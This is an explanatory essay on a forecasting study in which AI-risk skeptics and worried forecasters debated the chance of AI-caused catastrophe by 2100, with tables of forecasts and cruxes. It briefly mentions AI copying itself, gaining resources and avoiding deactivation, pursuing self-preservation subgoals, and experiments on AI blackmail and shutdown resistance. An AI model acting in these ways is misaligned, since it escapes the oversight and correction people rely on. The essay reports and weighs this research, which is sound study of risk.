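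In the study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events whose outcome by 2030 would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. The participants then made forecasts about the most promising ones.

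The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or an economy a small fraction of today's size.

| Median forecast | Worried group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 25% | 0.10% |
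| The same, afterwards | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60 percent of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI better than people in over 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes extinction or another very bad outcome within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics hardly changed their estimates during eight weeks of discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered theirs, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release, not because of the skeptics' arguments. Misunderstanding explains little of the gap between the two groups, because each could summarize the other's best arguments well.

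Both groups thought machines would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work this century, a stricter standard than several definitions of AGI. Yet one group thought a catastrophe about 170 times as likely as the skeptics did. The skeptics expected machines to take centuries to turn intellectual ability into power, partly because robots would lag behind and some important tasks would still need people. They also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and doubted that AI would have any reason to.

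The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also had different general habits of thought. The skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried participants started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. A reader commenting on the study asked whether the worried group trusts long arguments in general or only on this subject, which might be special pleading. The study can't show which is true. It was also small, and the researchers chose people who already disagreed strongly.

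### Why no single event would settle it

The best crux that the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a skeptic and a worried participant whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. If the answer was yes, they would end up 30.3 points apart, because the worried one would become much more worried. If it was no, they would be 19.2 points apart. Giving "yes" a 22 percent chance, a compromise between their two forecasts, the average gap afterwards would be

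$$0.22\times30.3+0.78\times19.2\approx21.6.$$

Even the best crux would therefore reduce the gap by only about one point, or 5 percent. Most of that reduction comes from the case in which nothing alarming happens and the worried participant becomes slightly less worried.

One reason is that someone who now gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can't consistently expect to become much more worried. If they thought there was a 20 percent chance that they would later raise their estimate to 1 percent, their estimate should already be at least 0.2 percent. The median skeptic said that a "yes" from METR would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1 percent, but gave a "yes" only a 1 percent chance.

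The two groups also wanted different evidence. The median worried participant would have lowered their estimate to 2 percent if most people who had studied the alignment problem (how to make AI do what people intend) accepted a solution in principle, and to 6 percent if leading safety researchers became much less worried. Neither event would have changed the median skeptic's estimate. The skeptics cared most about whether superforecasters changed their minds. Both groups said that four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI pursuing subgoals such as self-preservation would make no difference. The worried participants mostly expected these anyway, and some in both groups thought they would be easy to produce or hard to judge. The experiments on blackmail and shutdown provide similar evidence, so it isn't surprising that they haven't ended the argument.

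### The cruxes since 2023

Most of the events have until 2030 to happen, but some have already moved.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group's forecast | Skeptics' forecast | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 1% | In 2025 METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5; stronger models have followed |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | Christiano, one of the five, has become more worried |
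| Most people who have studied the alignment problem accept a solution in principle | 5% | 5% | No such agreement |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Very probably yes |

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported Christiano's growing concern in September. He could still change his mind by 2030, but if he doesn't, three of the other four would have to halve their estimates.

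An impressive result can matter little to this dispute, as the mathematics question shows. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the median skeptic had said that a proof would raise their estimate only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The median worried participant expected to be slightly less worried if it happened than if it didn't.

The two sides can also be judged by their forecasting record. The skeptics came from an earlier tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares that tournament's forecasts with events. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6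 percent. But across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who forecast well were no more or less worried about existential risk than people who forecast badly.

Superforecasters' mistakes about the pace of AI weaken the part of the skeptics' case that relies on time, though they don't refute the skeptics' view that killing everyone is hard. The skeptics gave very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and large falls in population or well-being, a 7.6 percent chance before 2100, 12 percent in the following century and 20 percent in the eight centuries after that. Someone who accepts their view of the dangers but thinks AI will gain power much sooner than 2450 should expect some of that later risk in this century.
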